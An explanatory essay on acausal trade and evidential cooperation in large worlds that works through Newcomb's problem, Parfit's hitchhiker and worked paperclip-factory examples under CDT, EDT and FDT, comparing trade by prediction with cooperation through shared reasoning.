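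The number of agents matters again when someone chooses between projects that different groups of agents would welcome. Finnveden imagines that ten times as many agents share his concern about suffering as share his idea of a good future, but that the first group's choices depend half as strongly on his own. That would make reducing suffering five times as valuable as he would otherwise think.

The Center on Long-Term Risk did some of the research on ECL, but its *Overview* of the subject says that ECL is not currently one of its research priorities.

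Finnveden's 10% is an average over his uncertainty, which makes it harder for sceptics to dismiss than a direct estimate would be. Suppose someone gives a 10% probability to the view that goals make no difference to dependence, and 90% to the view that there is no dependence between agents with different goals. If dependence within a group is the same on both views, her expected ratio is 1/10. To get it down to 1/100, she would have to be 99% sure of the second view. But for Alice to trade with Bob, he must also give some probability to dependence between agents with different goals. If he is sure that his choice is evidence only about other staplers, cBA is 0 and no amount of leverage can make up for it.

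## Acausal trade through prediction of the other agent

Even if Bob is sure that his choice is evidence only about other staplers, he still has a reason to help Alice if she can predict what he will do and uses that prediction to decide what to make in her own factory. This is the idea behind acausal trade, in which each agent helps because it expects the other to respond to its helping. According to LessWrong's reference entry *Acausal trade*, the traders need not be similar or have the same utility function.

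### The twin in the predictor's mind

Newcomb's problem, which Nozick published in 1969, shows how this kind of dependence arises. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time put the million in the opaque box only if she predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind. The contents of the boxes are already fixed, so a follower of CDT takes both.

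An FDT agent takes only the opaque box. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that the predictor has an accurate mental representation of the agent's decision function, though she doesn't run it as her own, so the agent in effect has a "twin" in the predictor's mind. When the agent supposes that her function returns "take one box", she also supposes that the predictor's model returned that answer, so the box is probably full. The agent expects $990,000 from taking one box and $11,000 from taking both.

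The predictor doesn't have to want money, and she might take both boxes herself in the agent's place. Her act depends on the agent's decision function only because she consulted a model of it. The model can be quite inaccurate. With these sums, taking one box is better if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss Parfit's hitchhiker, which is closer to a trade. A driver finds an agent dying in the desert and will take her to the city only if she agrees to pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce the agreement, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Being left behind would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. The expected loss is $10,990 for an agent who would pay, counting the 1% chance that the driver misjudges her, and $990,000 for one who wouldn't.

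In Parfit's hitchhiker, a follower of EDT doesn't pay the driver once she is safely in the city, because paying is no longer evidence about whether she gets the ride. If she foresees this in the desert, she can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves her there. A follower of FDT pays, and so gets the ride. So being predicted gives a follower of EDT a reason to keep her side of a bargain only while she doesn't know what the other side has done.

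### Two factories with a predictor

Alice and Bob each choose without seeing what the other does, so followers of EDT and FDT can both trade here. Suppose that Bob predicts Alice's choice and is right with probability p, whichever choice she makes. His policy is to help if he predicts that she will help, and otherwise to keep his factory on staples. If Alice helps, Bob helps with probability p. If she keeps, he helps only if he has predicted wrongly, which has probability 1 − p. She expects

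helping: 6p

keeping: 8(1 − p) + 2p = 8 − 6p

Helping is better when 12p > 8, which means p > 2/3. This is the same as the earlier threshold of c > 1/3, because c is now p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. If Bob is right 99% of the time, Alice expects 5.94 paperclips from helping and 2.06 from keeping. If he is right 60% of the time, she expects 3.6 from helping and 4.4 from keeping. Higher leverage lowers the threshold for p towards 1/2 but never below it.

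A predictor's overall success rate can be misleading. If nine out of ten people in Alice's position keep, Bob can be right 90% of the time by always predicting "keep". But then he never helps, and Alice gains nothing by helping. She needs to know how much more often he predicts help from people who do help than from people who don't.

The calculation also assumes that Bob's policy is conditional. The table gives Alice's paperclips for three policies, if his predictions are perfect.

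| Bob's policy | Alice helps | Alice keeps | Her better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always help | 6 | 8 | Keep |
| Always keep | 0 | 2 | Keep |
| Help only if he predicts that she will | 6 | 2 | Help |

Alice therefore has to predict that Bob will help *only if* she does, not just that he will help. Bob needs to predict the same about her, because if she helped unconditionally, he would do better to keep. If Alice thinks Bob follows this conditional policy with probability r and otherwise ignores her choice, c falls to r(2p − 1). With p at 0.8, r has to be above about 0.56 for helping to be her better choice.

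A common objection is that Alice could cheat by intending to help and then changing her mind at the last moment. LessWrong's answer is that a sufficiently intelligent partner would have predicted the change too. This is right if Bob's model covers her whole deliberation. If it covers only her intentions, she can gain by abandoning them, and Bob has no reason to help once he realises this.

CDT agents generally can't trade in this way. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) describes two programs, in separate rooms, that each cooperate after proving that the other will. They print their answers at the same time, so from a purely causal point of view each has an incentive to print "defect".

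There is an exception if Bob predicts Alice by simulating her in so much detail that she can't tell whether she is real or simulated. If she is simulated, choosing to help causes Bob to help, which adds 6 real paperclips. If she is real, helping results in 2 fewer paperclips. She should therefore help if she thinks she has more than a 1/4 chance of being simulated, provided that the simulated Alice cares about real paperclips.

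### Kindness, correlation and reciprocity

Bob might be more likely to help when Alice helps because he reasons as she does, because he has predicted her choice, or both. Another game separates these reasons from ordinary concern for the other player. Two civilisations see each other for the first time through a wormhole, and after today they will never meet again. Each sends one person to play. A player who cooperates has a 1% chance of dying, while a player who defects gives the other a 2% chance of dying. Each player's chance of dying is therefore 1% if both cooperate and 2% if both defect.

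There are three reasons why a player might cooperate.

- Kindness: she cares about the other player. K is the value she places on the other's survival, as a fraction of the value she places on her own.
- Correlation: the two players decide in similar ways. C is how much more likely the other is to cooperate if she does, because of this similarity.
- Reciprocity: the other player predicts her and responds to the prediction. R is how much more likely the other is to cooperate if she does, because of this response.

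Cooperating adds 1 percentage point to her own risk and removes 2 from the other player's, which is worth 2K to her. It also makes the other player more likely to cooperate, which reduces her own risk by 2(R + C) points. So she should cooperate if

R + C + K > 0.5.

The threshold is the inverse of the leverage, which is 2 in this game. The condition slightly overstates the case for cooperation when she cares about the other player, because it leaves out the 1% risk that the other takes by cooperating. The exact condition subtracts K(R + C)/2 from the left-hand side.

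Alice doesn't care about Bob or his staples, so her K is 0, and she should help if R + C is above 1/3. If R and C are both 0.2, neither is enough alone, but their sum is. A sceptic therefore can't rule out cooperation by showing separately that similarity and prediction are each too weak to support it.

R is probably small between strangers, because the other player's estimate of what you will do depends mostly on things your present choice doesn't affect, such as your past behaviour and their experience with people like you. People can often predict their friends well, partly because friends honestly describe how they reason in such situations. Neither civilisation in the wormhole game has this advantage.

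But a weak predictor can still give Alice a reason to help, because she cares about paperclips everywhere. Suppose she is one of 1,000 people whose trading partners can't tell them apart when predicting who will help. Each partner, including Alice's partner, Bob, correctly estimates the share of the 1,000 who help, and helps with a probability equal to that share.

If Alice helps, the share rises by 1/1,000, so each partner becomes 0.1 percentage points more likely to help. Bob's response alone is worth almost nothing to her, but across all the partners, she can expect one more to help. If everyone in the group wants paperclips, she gives up 2 paperclips and can expect 6 in return. If only some do, the return is proportionally lower, and she should help if more than a third of the group wants paperclips.

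The trade depends on the partners' estimates following what the group actually does. A partner who relies on an old survey, or on a general opinion of people like Alice, would have the same estimate whether or not she helps.

### Partners who may not exist

So far, Alice has known that Bob exists. In a series of posts called *Acausal trade*, Armstrong considers two agents that have different utility functions and each exist only with some probability. He compares several ways for them to balance their goals.

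In one version of acausal trade, a disembodied negotiator represents each utility function, and the two negotiators agree on terms before the universe begins. Neither knows whether an agent with its goals will ever exist. If they gave both functions equal weight, an agent that almost certainly won't exist would have as much influence as one that certainly will. Armstrong therefore thinks the best option is to weight each function by the probability that its agent exists.

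In the second, only the goals of agents that exist matter. Alice knows that she exists, so she gives Bob's goals a weight equal to the probability that he exists too. If they can't both exist, she gives his goals no weight.

For the two factories, if whether one agent exists is independent of whether the other does, the results are as follows.

| Chance that Alice exists | Chance that Bob exists | Negotiators settle the terms | Only existing agents count |
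|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | Both help | Both help |
| 30% | 30% | Both help | Both keep |
| 80% | 20% | Only Bob helps | Only Bob helps |

In the second row, the paperclip negotiator expects 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 paperclips if both agents would help and 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 if both would keep, so it accepts the deal. But an Alice who already exists can make 2 paperclips for certain, and helping would bring her only 1.8 on average. Treutlein's model also produces this "double decrease", which the negotiators avoid.

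In the third row, both factories make paperclips because the agent who wants them is much more likely to exist. Bob gets nothing, so he may prefer not to take part. Armstrong also considers agents who join only if they would be better off than without trade, and points out that such agents make the double decrease worse.

The negotiators' terms require Alice to set aside what she knows about herself. If she has no reason to do so, she should help when e(2p − 1) is above 1/3, where e is the probability that Bob exists and follows the conditional policy, and p is the probability that his predictions are right. If p is 90%, e has to be above about 42%.

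The two agents' estimates may also differ. If Bob is 90% sure that Alice exists but she is only 30% sure that he does, she keeps, and he loses a trade he would have welcomed. Treutlein makes a similar point about ECL, saying that differing beliefs can "put a tax on trade".

### What each agent has to know

In acausal trade, Alice helps Bob because he would not help her otherwise, so she needs to know how his choice depends on hers. In evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), she helps because her choice is evidence that agents like her make the corresponding choice, so she needs to know that their choices correlate with hers.

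| | Acausal trade by prediction | ECL |
|---|---|---|
| The other's goals | What this partner wants | Roughly what similar reasoners want, on average |
| The other's procedure | How the partner predicts and responds, which may be nothing like one's own procedure | That it resembles one's own on this question |
| Whether the other exists | How likely a partner is who models oneself | That many similar reasoners exist somewhere |
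| Whether the other keeps its side | A prediction, since nobody can check | An inference from one's own choice |

Very broad guesses about other agents' goals can be enough for ECL. Nguyen and Aldred argue in *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* that people today would find it nearly impossible to work out the exact values of an alien civilisation. But they are fairly confident that agents who think about ECL tend to want more resources rather than fewer, and so would welcome more opportunities to trade. An agent who acts on this guess doesn't need to know which distant reasoners she is helping.

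Neither ECL nor trade lets Alice check whether Bob cooperated, but this is a bigger problem for trade. In a comment on *Invitation to comment on a draft on multiverse-wide cooperation*, Oesterheld compares ECL to a prisoner's dilemma against a copy. A player doesn't need to see whether the copy cooperated, as long as she knew before choosing that it reasons as she does. In a trade, Bob's help depends on what he predicts about Alice, so he has to be able to tell whether she will help.

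The more Alice learns about how Bob makes his predictions, the more confident she can be that they respond to her choice. In ECL, by contrast, learning about Bob from sources other than her own choice tends to make that choice weaker evidence about him.

The distinction isn't sharp, however. Oesterheld suggests that superrationality may be a special case of acausal trade in which what the agents know already implies that their choices match, so they don't have to model each other explicitly. One could also treat trade as a special case of superrationality in which prediction links the agents' choices. ECL may also require some mutual modelling. Alice's choice gives her no evidence about people who dismiss the argument for ECL, so she has to consider whether Bob also reasons from the link between their choices, which includes considering what he thinks about her.

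### If goals are part of the decision function

On the strict view, a follower of FDT has no reason to cooperate through shared reasoning, as in ECL, with agents whose goals differ from hers. She can still trade with such an agent if he predicts her accurately. If Bob has an accurate model of Alice, the model computes *her* function, including her desire for paperclips. When she supposes that her function returns "help", she therefore supposes that his model also returns "help", and Bob acts on the model's output.

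Trade through prediction can also work if DiGiovanni's and Buhler's doubts about similarity are right, since a partner who models Alice doesn't need to share her origins or way of thinking. According to a comment on *Acausal normalcy*, a post about cooperation between distant civilisations, ECL is limited to agents whose decisions are already entangled with yours, while nested simulations are meant to create an indirect entanglement with agents who would otherwise have none.

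FDT's formula handles Newcomb's problem more easily than a trade between two predictors. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction depends on the agent's function, but not vice versa. If Alice and Bob each decide by modelling the other, their functions depend on each other, so the dependency graph has a loop. The formula borrows Pearl's method, which is normally used on graphs without loops. Anyone who uses FDT to defend acausal trade therefore has to explain how the loop resolves.

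### Circular models and distant partners

The loop is also a practical problem, because Alice and Bob would never finish deciding if each had to simulate the other. *Acausal normalcy* recommends that agents reason about each other instead, since an argument can refer to itself without starting an endless loop. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) proved that programs can reach mutual cooperation this way when they read each other's source code, which Alice and Bob don't have.

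Even without a regress, conditional policies can fail to determine the outcome. Suppose that Alice and Bob each help if and only if they predict that the other will. These policies are consistent with both helping and with neither helping, so Alice may know Bob's policy perfectly and still need a further reason to expect the better outcome.

Acausal trade requires knowledge that is hardest to get about distant agents. To trade with a particular Bob, Alice would have to infer that such an agent is likely to exist, what he wants and how he would respond to her. Bob would have to do the same for her, and his model would have to be good enough to distinguish her from a similar person who would not hold up her side of the trade. Oesterheld therefore considers superrationality much easier to apply than acausal trade. He recommends superrationality to humans, and observes that people usually discuss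 acausal trade only in connection with superintelligent AIs.

According to LessWrong, acausal trade also requires that the weaker agent can do something worthwhile for the stronger one. If Bob could make only 1 paperclip instead of 6, his help wouldn't make up for the 2 that Alice gives up, however well they predicted each other.

A large universe makes it more likely that someone like Bob exists, but it doesn't help any one partner model Alice accurately. *Acausal normalcy* suggests that instead of looking for individual partners, an agent should work out what distant traders as a whole would value and produce that, so that many of them reward it at once. Each trader would then need to predict only how that general kind of agent behaves, like the partners who can't tell Alice from 999 other people.

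This requires much less knowledge, but it gives up part of prediction's advantage over ECL. Alice's help now brings rewards to everyone the traders can't tell apart from her. Whether she gains depends on how many of those people want what she wants, and on whether the traders would have believed something different about the group if she hadn't helped.
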